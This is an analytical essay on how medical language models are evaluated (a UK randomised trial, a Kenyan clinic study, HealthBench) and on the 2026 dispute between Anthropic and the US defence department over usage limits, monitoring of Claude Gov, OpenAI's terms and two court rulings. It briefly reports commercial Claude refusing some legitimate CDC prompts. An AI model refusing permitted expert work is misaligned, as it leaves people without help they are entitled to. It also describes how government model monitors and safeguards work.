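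Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether this ability helps ordinary people. The researchers gave 1,298 participants in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

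The models did much better when given the scenarios directly than participants did with the models' help. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off searching online or relying on their own judgement.

The team also read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. An exam question avoids the first problem because its writer, unlike a patient, knows which facts matter and includes them.

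Suppose, using invented figures, that users mention the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and users draw the right conclusion from its reply 70% of the time. Users would then reach the right answer in 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 40%, of cases. A model that always named the right condition would raise this only to 42%. A model that asked better questions might raise it much more, but an exam that supplies all the facts doesn't test that skill.

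An exam score is reasonable evidence of what a model knows, but a poor guide to whether the public can use it safely. Simulated patients don't fully solve this problem, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated conversations also failed to predict the difficulties real people had. A company that wants to offer medical advice through a model has to test it with the people who will use it.

The three models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. The participants were also acting out a description, whereas someone who is really ill knows her own symptoms better but may be too frightened or confused to describe them well. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) tried to get closer to ordinary use by having university staff and students ask models about health concerns they might have themselves. It notes that most studies rely on exams,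 tidy case descriptions and administrative tasks, which leave out the vague questions people ask in daily life.

A study in Kenya found a benefit when a model advised clinicians, who then treated the patients. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. However, the study found no clear difference in whether patients later said they felt better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

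The two studies are compatible. In Nairobi, a trained person had already asked the questions, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, and could ignore a bad warning. Bean and colleagues' participants had to do all of this without training. A company could reasonably cite the Kenyan results when selling a similar tool to clinics, but those results are little evidence of what happens when patients use the model alone.

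### What physicians' ratings add

Companies can also collect new feedback for medical use. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should contain or avoid, and assigned points to each criterion, rather than choosing the better of two replies.

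For example, a physician might give 10 points for telling the user with the sudden headache to get emergency care, 6 for asking when it started and 4 for using plain language. The physician might also take away 8 for suggesting a painkiller and a nap. A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language but also suggests the nap gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 available points, or 30%. Scoring two replies this way can show that both are bad, which a preference between them can't.

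A language model does the grading, because physicians couldn't read every reply from every new model. To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met a smaller set of criteria. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though that agreement was far from perfect. This is good enough for comparing models, but where physicians disagree about what a reply should contain, a high score may partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the criteria.

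OpenAI collected more feedback for ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions that it announced in January 2026. The company said more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the model's outputs over 600,000 times. These physicians knew they were judging health advice, so their feedback raises fewer doubts about permission than old ratings from general chat. Their feedback is also far better evidence of whether the advice is good, because they could notice when the model failed to ask a question that an ordinary annotator would overlook.

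Still, the physicians judged text, and HealthBench scores only the model's next reply, so it can't show whether the user understood the reply, believed it or went to hospital. Many of the failures in Bean and colleagues' trial happened after the model replied, or before, when the user left something out. A model could do well on every criterion and still help few patients. To find out whether it helps, a company would have to follow people who use the product and compare their health with that of similar people who don't.

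### Specialised models and Claude's constitution

Safety training meant for the public can make a model less useful to experts. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. A model may need to be cautious when an anonymous user asks how a virus spreads, but give a disease control agency a full answer.

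Anthropic makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. The US defence department has used them since March 2025. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't change what the model does.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) covers the company's mainline, general-access models. It says that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution", and that Anthropic will keep evaluating its approach as it develops more specialised products. The passage doesn't name those models or describe how they differ.

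A customer therefore can't assume that Claude Gov follows the published constitution, or that it benefits from the constitution-based training that reduced misbehaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. It may benefit, since Anthropic also trains Claude Gov to follow human values and intentions. But the evidence comes from other models, so an agency would have to ask Anthropic for details or test its own version.

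### The dispute over military limits

From the start, Anthropic's terms for the defence department banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The terms allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

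That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

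Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

#### Whether the model is reliable enough

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about evidence. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that current AI isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He left open their later use, writing that they may prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI more reliable, but that the department hadn't accepted.

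Claude's record in government couldn't settle whether it was fit for fully autonomous weapons, because it hadn't been used in them. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the arguments over terms, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance, and Hegseth said it had "exquisite capabilities". But that praise was for other uses, such as summarizing intelligence reports. An analyst can discard a poor summary, whereas a fully autonomous weapon acts before anyone has reviewed its choice. Nor does a security clearance show that a company's model can tell a soldier from a civilian, since it means only that the department trusts the company with secrets.

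Amodei's statement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't check his judgement. The department also offered no public evidence that Claude was ready. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If that was true, the ban would have changed little in practice, and the argument was mostly about whether Anthropic could impose it.

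#### Whether the use is wrong

Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would remain even if the model never made a mistake. The US government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would make such surveillance more dangerous. In emails to the department, he also raised a lesser worry about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

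Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. He and Amodei may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Amodei was worried partly about the government combining data that it can lawfully buy. A contract that allows every lawful use wouldn't obviously prevent this, and the people being watched have no say in the contract.

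#### Who may decide

Hegseth objected above all to a company deciding what the military may do. He told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that military authority doesn't belong to a tech company, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In response to the California ruling, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that a supplier can refuse government business but can't become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations.

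Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic later said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations.

Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If a commander had to do that during an operation, the supplier would have some control over the operation. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage terms, and treated the call as part of an offer to relax those terms.

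A limit on use is easier to defend when both sides accept it in advance. A company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong, and a government may decline to buy on those terms. Voters can hold a government to account for military decisions more directly than they can a supplier, which is a strong reason to leave those decisions to the government. But that authority doesn't make the model more reliable, and a clause that permits all lawful uses may let the department use the model in ways nobody has tested.

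### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also accepted the phrase Anthropic had rejected.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
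|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses, apart from the two bans | "All lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model won't independently direct such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
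| How the company can enforce the limits | By contract only; it can't see how the department uses the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards, and has cleared staff involved |

OpenAI's published wording is weaker on weapons. It forbids the model to direct a weapon by itself only where some rule already requires human control, so it adds little protection if the department changes its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" in general.

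A strength of the same clause is that it requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before anyone uses the model in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. OpenAI and the department therefore haven't assumed that a model approved for office work is fit for weapons. Anthropic also avoids that assumption, but by banning the use altogether.

OpenAI also relies heavily on cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but less so for a weapon with a working connection, since a model in a data centre could in principle choose the weapon's targets.

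OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The new wording covers commercially bought personal data, which had been one of Amodei's main worries. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. But the ban applies to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover a system that gathers a lot of information about Americans while looking for something else.

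Outsiders can't easily tell how well these safeguards work. The Intercept (2026) observed that OpenAI had offered no proof that its limits would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claims about surveillance misleading at best. OpenAI can at least run its own checks on how its models are used, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov.

OpenAI keeps full control of the safeguards around its model and can update them, which also makes the official case against Anthropic look odd. Michael had warned that Anthropic could change its model or its safeguards during an operation. But Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. If a supplier's technical control were the main danger, OpenAI's arrangement would seem riskier.

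### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two different laws to exclude it, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The judge found no sign that Anthropic would do this, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. She added that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

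On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The second law is broader, and the majority held that it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. They found that Anthropic does this when it trains each new version of Claude to behave in certain ways. They accepted that its intentions were noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product.

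The majority's reading could reach far beyond this dispute, because any developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is deliberately denying some of its functions. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier with good evidence that its model wasn't ready for a use might then hesitate to say so in a contract.

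On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argued in *Lawfare* (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) that the court would probably agree, since it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

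Neither ruling decided whether Claude could safely control a weapon. If Claude is replaced with another company's model, the department's years of experience with Claude won't show whether the new model could do so safely, even if the new supplier permits every lawful use.
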